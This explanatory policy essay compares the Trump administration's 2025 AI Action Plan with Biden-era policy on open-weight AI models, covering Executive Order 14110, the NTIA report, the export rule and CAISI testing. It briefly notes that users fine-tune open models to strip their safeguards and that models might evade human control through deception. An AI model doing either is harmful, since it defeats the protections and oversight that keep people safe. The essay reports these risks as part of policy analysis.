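# Did Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan continue Biden-era support for open-weight models?

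## The claim and the documents behind it

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), on 23 July 2025. In about a page on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the plan urged the federal government to create a supportive environment for them. A year earlier, under President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had studied the most powerful of these models. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), advised the government to monitor their risks and, for the time being, not to restrict them.

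Anyone who reads the two documents together may conclude that Trump's plan continued Biden-era support for open-weight models, as specialists call models that developers publish in this way. The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) drew a conclusion of that sort about the strategy as a whole, while Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) found the support for open models "unexpected". Part of the disagreement comes from the claim itself, which can mean at least three things:

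- Neither administration restricted open-weight models. This is a claim about rules, and one binding limit on publishing weights, from either president, would refute it.
- Both administrations encouraged open-weight models. Leaving an activity alone is not the same as encouraging it, so this needs statements, programmes or money in favour of openness on both sides.
- The Trump administration carried on the Biden administration's policy. This needs a link between the two, such as a programme that officials kept going or a recommendation that they took up. Two governments can reach similar views for unrelated reasons.

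Evidence that neither president restricted open-weight models therefore does little to show whether both encouraged them. Even proof that both did would not establish that Trump's officials were continuing Biden's policy.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, the developer runs the model on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights until it does the task well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

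An open-weight model has weights that the developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and people can use it only through a website or software connection that the developer or a partner controls. Open-source AI, in the stricter sense, means that the developer releases the code and information about the training data as well as the weights. Official and journalistic writing often blurs the distinction between open-weight and open-source. The Action Plan puts "open-source and open-weight" AI under a single heading and treats the two alike, and Axios (2024) described the NTIA report as being about "open source" models, although the agency had considered only weights.

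Some releases fall between fully open and fully closed. NTIA described developers who give weights only to vetted researchers, or who release a model in stages so that they can find problems before widening access. Some publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, though such terms can be hard to enforce.

Publishing a model's weights is, in practice, irreversible. A developer can ask a hosting site such as Hugging Face to remove the files, but people who have already downloaded them can pass them on. NTIA's example was the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Takedown requests are somewhat more effective for very large or heavily used models, because these are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

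The developer also cannot monitor misuse of an open-weight model or cut anyone off, because users can run it on their own machines. Running it this way lets a hospital or bank, for example, keep its data to itself, which is a large part of the appeal. Users can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data, for far less than it costs to build one from scratch, and some do this to remove the safeguards. NTIA acknowledged that people get around the safeguards of closed models too, but judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. A government that wants to keep a dangerous model's weights out of circulation therefore has to act before the developer publishes them.

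### What Executive Order 14110 did

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Two of its passages matter most for open-weight models, and both use the term "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), that has at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in many contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria is still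 covered if it has safeguards against such uses.

The NTIA report has the same limit, so its advice concerned large and potentially dangerous models. The Action Plan's statements on open models have no such limit and apply equally to a small model on a laptop and to the largest models.

Section 4.6 of the order commissioned the NTIA report. In it, Biden acknowledged that widely available weights had substantial benefits for innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send him a report with "policy and regulatory recommendations". The consultation was to cover voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing the risks. Section 4.6 neither restricted nor endorsed open-weight models.

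Section 4.2 did impose duties. Using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. The companies had to disclose:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they secured them;
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them against theft;
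- how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

Until the Secretary set a technical definition, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The thresholds apply equally to open and closed models. The item about protecting weights fits awkwardly with a plan to release them, and the order contains no guidance for companies that plan to do so.

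Section 4.2 of Biden's order required companies to report red-team results to the government, but it did not require them to run tests. The reported tests were to be based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, had yet to write. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a list of dangers that included biological weapons and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests would have had no results to send. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert mistook the section for a testing requirement on the day the Action Plan came out, when he wrote in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research* that the order had grouped open models with others needing "pre-release testing" above 10^26 operations.

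No sentence in section 4.2 orders a company to run a test, though this is arguable for the period after NIST's guidance, when the clause seems to assume that companies will have tested. Elsewhere in the order, Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security for recommendations on overseeing models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, including possible "requirements for safety evaluations" and rules on publication. He would hardly have needed that advice if section 4.2 already imposed such requirements. Section 4.2 also did not require official approval for release, so a company that had filed its reports could publish the weights without violating the section.

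### From the order to the plan

| Date | Event | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Binds federal agencies; reporting duties for companies |
| 26 February 2024 | NTIA's request for comment appears in the Federal Register; 332 comments follow | Consultation |
| 30 July 2024 | NTIA publishes its report | Advice to the President |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Binds federal agencies |
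| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for an AI action plan within 180 days | Binds federal agencies |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes the Action Plan | Recommendations |

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, six months before the Action Plan, although accounts sometimes conflate the two events. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Trump confirmed the date in a letter to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, which Congress printed with the revoking order as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The Action Plan mentions the revocation only as one of the steps that Trump had "already taken".

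A second mistake is to credit the revocation to Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its opening paragraphs make the mistake easy because they mention revoking "certain existing AI policies and directives", but section 5 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which had been revoked three days earlier. Trump made the same mistake in December 2025, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he traced the revocation to the order of 23 January. A summary in the OECD's policy database goes further, stating that Executive Order 14179 revoked Biden's order "and all actions taken under it". If that were right, the NTIA report would have been revoked too.

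### Advice from below, recommendations from above

Neither the NTIA report nor the Action Plan is law. The NTIA report was advice from an agency whose role, according to the press release accompanying the report, is to advise the President on telecommunications and information policy (NTIA, 2024). Axios overstated the report's force when it wrote that the Biden administration was "instructing" the government not to restrict open models, though it correctly described a policy recommendation later in the same article. The advice had political backing from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who praised the report in the press release as a roadmap for "embracing openness". But the report gave developers no new right to publish weights, and Biden remained free to ignore it.

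The plan came from higher up, signed by Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They described its contents as "policy recommendations". Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025), from the university's institute for human-centered AI, also classed the plan's actions as advisory, in contrast to an executive order. The institute counted 103 recommended actions, about a third without a lead agency and none with a timetable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise stressed that the key proposals were only proposals and relied on tools the federal government already had.

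Trump gave parts of the plan legal force on the day of its release by signing three executive orders. They covered permits for data centres, exports of American AI and what the administration calls "woke AI" in government. None was specifically about open-weight models. The Action Plan left the decision whether to release these models "fundamentally up to the developer", which was also the position under Biden.

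The two documents have about equally little legal force, but the 2025 plan carries more political weight. The 2024 document was a Commerce Department agency's advice to the President on what he might do. In the 2025 plan, the President's own senior advisers told agencies what they should do, which gives an agency head more reason to act.

### What the revocation did to the NTIA report

Revoking Biden's AI executive order changed very little for open-weight models, as far as the record shows. When a president revokes an executive order, its instructions lapse, but NTIA had already carried out the one in section 4.6, to consult the public and write a report, half a year before Trump took office.

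Trump did order a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order, and the OECD's summary is wrong on this point. In Executive Order 14148, he told the heads of his domestic and economic policy councils to review all actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". In Executive Order 14179, he told his AI and security advisers to look for actions under Executive Order 14110 that might stand in the way of American dominance in AI, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. Neither instruction mentions the NTIA report.

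There is no sign that the review led anyone to withdraw NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). The agency's web page for the report stayed online after the revocation without a withdrawal notice, as did the fact sheet summarising NTIA's (2024) advice to refrain from restricting "currently available systems". This is weak evidence, since agencies leave many old pages up. A formal withdrawal would have changed little anyway, because the report only gave advice and had no legal effect.

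Section 4.2 had required the Commerce Secretary to collect information about the largest models, including open ones. That reporting requirement ended on 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order. NTIA had advised against restricting open models on the understanding that the government would monitor them, and this was one of the orders that provided for that monitoring.

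## The case for continuity and the case for a break

Hardly anyone has argued in print that Trump's support for open-weight models continued Biden's. The evidence that it did comes mostly from what Biden's officials said and did. The view that Trump broke with Biden's approach has more named supporters, including researchers and journalists who wrote about the plan in the week it came out.

### What Biden's officials said

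In July 2024 the Commerce Department presented its policy as support for open models. NTIA titled its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", and in its fact sheet it described its recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available. Reporters described the policy similarly. In *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now*, O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press that the White House was "coming out in favor" of open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast, a trade publication, was more direct, titling its article *Biden-Harris Administration Wants to Keep AI Models Open* (2024).

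Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA under Biden, spoke in favor of openness before his agency began writing its report. He opened the agency's review on 13 December 2023 with a speech at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group. In the speech, *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models*, Davidson (2023) said that closed systems can hold back experimentation and that wider access to a technology spreads its benefits to more people. He also relayed the concern that a few companies might end up controlling the most important models.

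He spent about as much time on the dangers. He repeated a venture capitalist's remark that "You don't open source the Manhattan Project." He thought this might be extreme, but said there were "clear concerns" about releasing the most advanced models without safeguards. He concluded, "This does not need to be an either-or debate."

By the following July, Davidson was a little warmer. "A year ago, there was a strong narrative about risk," he told O'Brien, whereas the new report took "a more balanced view" and showed real benefits in openness. If Davidson was right about the change of mood, how much continuity one finds depends on which Biden document one compares with Trump's plan. The plan differs more from the executive order, issued in October 2023 when fear of powerful models was high, than from the 2024 report.

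But Davidson and NTIA always attached a condition to their support. In the press release announcing its support for open models, NTIA also asked the government to gather evidence and act on it, "including possible restrictions on model weight availability, if warranted". The White House attached no such condition when it called for a supportive environment for open models a year later. The 2024 statements are therefore good evidence that Biden's Commerce Department encouraged open-weight models, but weaker evidence that it encouraged them in the same way Trump's advisers later did.

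### The export rule that left open weights alone

The Biden administration's last major rule on AI is a better test of its position on open models than any speech, because officials writing an actual restriction on powerful models had to decide whether to include open ones. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned computer chips, but it also included what *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, called the first export controls on AI models. Companies would need a licence to send abroad the weights of certain closed models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's executive order.

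Open-weight models escaped the control, and ArentFox Schiff explained how:

- Weights that a developer had published were exempt, because American export regulations do not apply to published software and technology.
- A model that someone had built from an open-weight one was generally exempt too. It lost the exemption if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25% of the operations behind the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher.
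- A closed model was exempt if its training had taken fewer operations than that of the most advanced published model. If a developer had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, closed models below that level would have dropped out of the control.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) repeated the point in its guidelines for companies seeking approved status for their data centres, stating that nothing in them was to apply to or prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The White House's announcement, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also said that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, agreed that no open-weight model was affected, and noted that no existing closed model was above the threshold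 either.

This is the best single piece of evidence for continuity. Biden's officials had a legal tool for restricting models, but they applied it only to closed ones and tied its scope to the progress of open ones.

Two things weaken this argument. First, export law already exempted published technology, so BIS was partly leaving an old principle in place. BIS did weigh the matter, however. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong that calls the rule "largely symbolic" because of its exemptions, quotes BIS as finding that the benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". Second, the word "currently" made this judgement provisional, much like NTIA's six months earlier.

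The other weakness is that Trump's officials did not keep the rule. In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as "now defunct". Dropping the rule made no difference to people who publish weights, since it had never restricted them, but it means the exemption cannot count as a Biden policy that Trump continued.

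### The same agency, with a different job

The Action Plan has one institutional link to the Biden years. It gives NTIA the job of bringing interested parties together and helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* pointed out that NTIA had run the public consultation on open weights under Biden. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects found the assignment "unexpected" but welcome.

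NTIA's involvement under both presidents is weak evidence of continuity on its own, because an agency can serve presidents with quite different aims. In 2024 NTIA was considering whether the government should restrict open-weight models, and in 2025 the White House wanted it to promote their adoption. The plan's section on open models also does not mention NTIA's earlier report.

The plan's proposals on computing power are a stronger link to Biden-era policy because they keep an existing programme going. The plan's section on open models proposes to expand the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal pilot that gives researchers computing power, data and models. Interconnects described that work as largely under way already, and Stanford HAI called the proposal a "renewed commitment". But the NAIRR serves AI research in general, and a scientist can use it without using an open-weight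 model.

### The observers who saw a shift

Lambert made the most direct case for a break. In Interconnects, he called the plan "a shift from previous federal policy". He wrote that Biden's executive order had "little to say about open models", and that the NTIA report was "far more positive" but had much less power to set the agenda. Lambert had a stake in the result, because he had co-written a submission to the White House about the plan on behalf of Ai2, a research institute, and was campaigning for American open models to match those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

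Part of Lambert's argument rests on his mistake about testing in the executive order. His point about the agenda is stronger, since the plan did carry more political weight than the report. He also acknowledged that the executive branch has few ways of its own to hand out money or make rules, and he valued the plan largely as a signal.

Stanford HAI called the plan "the strongest federal endorsement to date" of open-source and open-weight models, and listed the promotion of open models among the market-driven approaches that set the plan apart from Biden's executive order. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* likewise described the administration as throwing "its weight behind open models". Neither description means that the plan reversed Biden-era policy. "Strongest" implies that there were weaker endorsements before it, and Stanford HAI was comparing the plan with the 2023 order, which took no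 position on open weights, rather than with the report that the order commissioned.

Other observers stressed how surprising the support was. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called it "a surprise move on open-source" with "an unsurprising motive". Semafor was surprised because members of Trump's administration were worried that China was benefiting from technology that Americans shared. Chinese researchers had reportedly built military applications on Llama, the model family that Meta releases partly openly, and American start-ups were using DeepSeek's model. This kind of surprise reflects expectations about the hawks around Trump, who might have been expected to oppose open models, and is not evidence that Biden had opposed them.

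Separately, Semafor wrote that the Biden administration "was seen as less friendly" to open models, and that this had led companies such as Meta to launch publicity campaigns for them. The article does not name anyone who saw the administration that way or cite a measure that hurt open models. Still, the reputation may have been understandable, because from October 2023 until July 2024 companies knew that the government was considering regulating open weights but not what NTIA would recommend.

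*Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025), which collected responses for Tech Policy Press, offers limited evidence on this question. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, called the difference between the two administrations "effectively night and day" and accused Biden's of trying to "command and control" the AI industry. He was talking about AI policy as a whole and did not mention open models. CDT, where Davidson had given his speech, did address them. It called the plan "a missed opportunity" and objected to much of it, but counted the promotion of open models among its good points, so critics of Trump's wider AI policy could evidently support this part of it.

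### Andreessen's account of the Biden White House

The most dramatic evidence for a break comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said he had attended alarming meetings about AI with Biden officials in the spring of 2024. In November he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the officials had described "full government control" over "a small number of large companies" (transcribed by the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, 2024). A few weeks later he told the journalist Bari Weiss that they had said "don't fund AI startups", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He also recalled a threat to classify the mathematics behind AI, as the government had done with parts of physics in the Cold War.

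These remarks are about start-ups and mathematics, and he did not mention published weights. But if the officials meant what he says they told him, open-weight models had a poor future, because a government that wanted to deal with a few companies under its control would probably not have let anyone put powerful models on the internet.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, contradicted Andreessen on the same podcast. "I don't think it's true," he said, as reported in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had been in a room with the administration and other companies and had never heard "anything like that". Altman had a stake in the matter, since OpenAI would presumably have been one of the favoured companies, and he may not have attended the meetings Andreessen described. But he was also critical of Biden's team, and in the same answer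 questioned whether it was competent enough to run such a scheme.

Andreessen had his own interests. His firm had invested in Mistral, which publishes open weights, and he sat on Meta's board. He had also given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. TechCrunch noted that nobody knew whom he had met or how they remembered it, and that Biden's public measures were milder than the plans he recounted. But TechCrunch overstated the contrast by describing the executive order as a series of voluntary commitments, when its reporting requirements were mandatory.

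Andreessen and Horowitz told a less alarming version of the story on a podcast recorded in July 2024, which Techdirt's hostile 2026 article *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes at length. They said they had met Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, chief of staff Jeff Zients and national security adviser Jake Sullivan. Horowitz complained that the White House believed "only a few companies will be able to field big models". That is a forecast about the industry, whereas by November Andreessen was describing a plan to bring it about. The two men may have had different conversations in mind, or have been more guarded in the summer, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the story with caution.

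The government's later actions also count against treating the account as a description of Biden's policy. Within a few months of the meetings, Raimondo's department advised against restricting open weights, and the following January it left them out of its export controls. Some officials may well have wanted an industry of a few tightly controlled companies, but the administration's policy on open models did not reflect that.

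In March 2026 David Sacks, one of the three officials who had signed the Action Plan, answered "True" to Andreessen's account, as the campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. His reply suggests that he wanted to move away from Biden's AI policy, which makes it hard to believe that he had set out to continue it. His agreement does not, however, make Andreessen's account more reliable.

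### Vance and support across party lines

Republicans had their own reasons to like open models well before the plan. On the day NTIA published its report, O'Brien reported that JD Vance, then a senator and Trump's running mate, had already voiced strong support for open-source AI and had warned that the heads of big technology companies were pushing for regulations that could entrench their position. Davidson had raised a similar concern about competition in his 2023 speech.

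This undercuts both the case for continuity and the case for a break. If Vance, the next vice president, and Biden's head of NTIA were both speaking up for open models in 2024, the support in Trump's plan was not a new idea in Washington. But Trump's advisers could have got the same view from Vance, or from investors such as Andreessen, and written the same page even if NTIA's 2024 report had never existed.

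### Who has found continuity, and in what

Several observers found continuity between the two administrations' AI policies, but their examples came from areas other than open weights. Stanford HAI found it in the evaluation of models, access to computing and the use of AI in science, but counted open models as a change. In *On AI security risks, US plan shows overlap between Trump, Biden*, written for the regulatory news service MLex, Whitford (2025) saw "a certain continuity", particularly in "studying and testing advanced models". Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* found "notable continuity" in the growth of American AI companies, the government's own use of AI, and permits and regulation. It mentioned open models only to say that their advocates had celebrated the plan and that the executive branch has limited means to help them.

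No named observer appears to have said that Trump's support for open-weight models continued Biden's. The Diplomat's article was about the strategy as a whole. The Open Source Initiative came closest with its remark about NTIA, but that remark only identified the agency and drew no conclusion about policy.

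## What the plan kept from the NTIA report and what it left out

The NTIA report and the Action Plan give much the same reasons for supporting open-weight models. NTIA also wanted officials to watch for dangerous models and stay able to restrict their weights, whereas the plan's section on open models only discusses encouraging them.

| | NTIA report (2024) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits claimed | Access for small firms, research, control over data, competition, safety research, outside audits | Flexibility for start-ups, control over sensitive data, academic research |
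| Reason for federal interest | Gaining the benefits while managing the risks | American leadership, since open models could become global standards |
| Tools of support | NAIRR, research incentives, possible subsidies, diplomacy | A market for computing power, NAIRR, a research strategy, meetings on small-business adoption |
| Monitoring | Risk indicators with thresholds, and audits, compulsory where appropriate | Tests of frontier models in partnership with developers, in a separate section |
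| Option to restrict weights | Kept open for future models | Not mentioned |

### How NTIA measured risk

NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that publishing weights adds to what closed models and other technologies already pose. If a search engine would give a criminal the same help, the marginal risk is nil. To count as marginal, a risk had to meet three conditions:

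- Open dual-use models pose more of it than closed ones do.
- Dual-use models pose more of it than smaller AI models and non-AI technologies do.
- Future open models would add to the risk from those already published. This condition matters mainly for decisions about restricting weights, because nobody can recall the models already in circulation.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It didn't want rules for open models to be "unduly stricter" than those for other systems with a similar balance of risk and benefit. But it rejected the idea that a developer may as well publish an unsafe model because equally unsafe ones already exist.

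NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than information already on the internet. It thought the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear. It was most certain about the harm from sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, which open models had made cheap to produce in large numbers. But the models people used for this had far fewer than 10 billion parameters, so a restriction on dual-use foundation models would not have covered them.

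NTIA acknowledged a weakness in its method. Researchers mostly study models already released, so evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its weights were public, when a restriction would have little effect. NTIA therefore proposed looking for early warnings.

### Three options for the government

NTIA considered restricting weights, evaluating models continuously while staying able to respond, and accepting or promoting openness.

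Restricting open weights could mean export controls, licences, compulsory staged release or a ban on publication. Restrictions might make it harder for criminals and rival states to build on American models. But they would also hinder research, including safety research, and could drive investment and talent abroad. They would achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar models. Some respondents to the consultation also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

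Accepting openness would leave industry and researchers to deal with the risks. Promoting it could involve subsidies, government purchasing rules or favourable regulation. NTIA thought accepting openness would burden developers least and promoting it might help universities regain ground from companies in AI research. But it saw "significant drawbacks" in both. The government would find it harder to understand new risks and prepare for them, and incentives might make many of the risks worse.

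NTIA recommended continuous evaluation because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It added that a ban would make the missing evidence harder to gather. It also acknowledged that monitoring would cost the government money and could burden small companies, and that if officials did it badly, they might spend a great deal without reducing the risks much.

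This choice still allowed the government to promote open models. NTIA also recommended that the government support openness while monitoring the risks, and suggested subsidies as one form of support. So its objection was to promoting the most powerful open models without monitoring the risks.

### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them effectively. Much of its advice set out three steps for building that capacity.

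The first was to collect evidence. NTIA wanted the government to standardise tests and audits and, where it had the authority, to require audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones, because their abilities give early warning of what anyone may soon be able to download. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models needed testing before their developers published the weights. For each risk, officials would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each one and a list of possible responses.

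Next, officials would evaluate the evidence. They would track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. A restriction works best within that period. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). NTIA also advised against judging models by size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

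The last step was to act if the marginal risks came to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. The government might bar a developer from publishing weights but let the public use the model through a hosted service, or in an extreme case bar public use entirely. It might instead leave the model alone and intervene elsewhere, such as by controlling dangerous materials. NTIA did not examine in detail whether the government already had the legal power to restrict weights or would need Congress to grant it.

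Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, supported this approach. *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (2024), by Venzke, described it as more than "wait and see" because it required the government to invest in the staff and systems needed to assess harms and respond to them. On that reading, a government that left weights unrestricted without building this capacity would follow only half of NTIA's advice.

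### How a restriction could come about

In an appendix, NTIA showed how such a decision might work, using the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. One indicator was how much specialist education a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none. The other was how easily that person could get the materials, from heavily regulated suppliers to ordinary shops.

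Each indicator has four levels, so the table has 16 cells. The possible responses are doing nothing, restricting certain classes of model, restricting materials, or tightening controls on how customers fine-tune closed models.

NTIA worked through one cell of the table, in which someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon using a language model and materials from a specialist supplier, and no law limited the sale. In that case, NTIA said, the government should consider restricting either certain classes of model, including their weights, or the materials. If the law already regulated those sales heavily, the response in the table for the same person is to do nothing. But if an average person could make the weapon despite heavy regulation of the materials, the only response in the table is to restrict models, presumably because controls on materials could not be tightened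 much further.

Restricting models is a possible response in 11 of the table's 16 cells, and in two of those it is the only response. NTIA stressed that the table was an illustration and that experts would have to set the real thresholds, so these counts don't predict how often the government would have intervened. They do show that NTIA took restriction seriously and had thought about what might lead to it.

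### The plan's page on open models

The White House gave three practical reasons for supporting open models. Start-ups can use them without depending on a closed model's provider, businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and academics often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The White House also saw strategic value in open models because they could become global standards in parts of business and research, and it wanted the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values".

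While leaving release decisions to developers, Trump's advisers recommended five actions to support open models:

1. Develop a financial market for computing power. Companies that need a lot of it must often sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers, which many start-ups and most academics cannot afford. The advisers had in mind spot and forward markets like those for commodities, where buyers can pay for what they need now or fix a price for later.
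2. Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the NAIRR pilot.
3. Build a lean, lasting organisation to run the NAIRR and connect more researchers and teachers to it.
4. Publish a new national strategy for AI research and development.
5. Have NTIA hold meetings on the adoption of open models by smaller businesses.

Only the fifth action mentions open models. The other four could help people who build or study them, but cheaper computing power would be just as useful to a start-up training a closed model.

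The plan's actions are also milder than some of the tools NTIA had considered. The plan includes no subsidy specifically for open models and no rule that agencies should prefer them when buying AI. Its language is more favorable to open models than the NTIA report's, but NTIA went further in one respect by suggesting that public money could support them directly.

### Where the documents agree

All three of the White House's practical reasons are in the NTIA report. NTIA wrote that open models could help start-ups compete, and that the owner of a closed model might cut off a start-up that threatened the owner's business. It valued the control over data that open weights allow, and expected open weights to let universities and non-profits contribute more to AI research.

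The NAIRR is the clearest example of a practical proposal that appears in both documents. NTIA called it a "promising" way to subsidise open models because its work plan already included the principles of open source and open science, and the Action Plan includes two actions on it.

The White House's hope that open models would become global standards is close to a strategic argument NTIA made in 2024. NTIA wrote that American open models could attract users abroad, strengthen alliances and help the United States set global norms for AI. It also wrote that developing countries with access to these models might use fewer models from rival states.

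But NTIA weighed these advantages against the risk that rival states would use American weights for military and intelligence work. Those states could also build on published models to avoid some of the computing costs that American chip export controls were meant to impose. NTIA also doubted that applications built on American open models would necessarily uphold democratic values. The plan's section on open models includes the strategic advantages but not these reservations.

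The plan also leaves out some of the benefits NTIA had found, such as making models easier for outsiders to audit and letting more people study their safety. These would have been good arguments for openness, but they assume that models can be unsafe or biased, and the plan's section on open models does not discuss harm.

### No thresholds and no reserved power

The plan's section on open models contains no risk thresholds, no request to track how much time policymakers have to act, and no reserved power to restrict weights. Of NTIA's three options, it is closest to accepting or promoting openness, which NTIA had advised against for the most powerful models. There is less conflict over smaller models, because NTIA's recommendations did not cover them.

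However, the plan does not rule out restricting model weights, and officials could cite some passages elsewhere in it to support a restriction, though none of them mentions open-weight models. In the introduction, the White House calls for "constant vigilance" against the misuse and theft of advanced technology and for monitoring of "emerging and unforeseen risks". A later section discusses balancing the spread of cutting-edge AI with national security, but its only recommendation is to help companies protect their work from hackers, insiders and similar threats. The plan also calls for wider international controls on the "AI tech stack", a term that elsewhere covers models as well as chips.

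To reduce the risk of biological weapons, the plan would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. This controls materials instead of models, an option NTIA had also left open. In NTIA's scheme, such a measure can reduce the danger from an open model without restricting its weights. The White House did not present the requirement as a condition of supporting open models, but it shows that a government can leave weights unrestricted without ignoring the risks.

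### Does CAISI do the monitoring?

The best argument for continuity is that the monitoring appears elsewhere in the plan. The White House wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, to test the most advanced models, called frontier models, for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. It also asked CAISI to look for hidden flaws in foreign models and to compare American and foreign capabilities. The plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks in all, according to NIST's December 2025 page *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

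CAISI is the new name of the US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models before and after release. The reasoning is similar too. NTIA wanted to study closed models because they offer a preview of open ones, and the White House wrote that risks in American frontier models were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have.

CAISI has produced figures of the kind NTIA wanted. It tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February. By these comparisons, policymakers had about six months to prepare for an open-weight model with GLM-5.2's overall capabilities and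 about four months to prepare for one with its cyber capabilities.

The plan kept only part of what NTIA recommended. NTIA wanted the power to compel some audits, but companies work with CAISI voluntarily. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release, but such agreements apply only to the companies that sign them.

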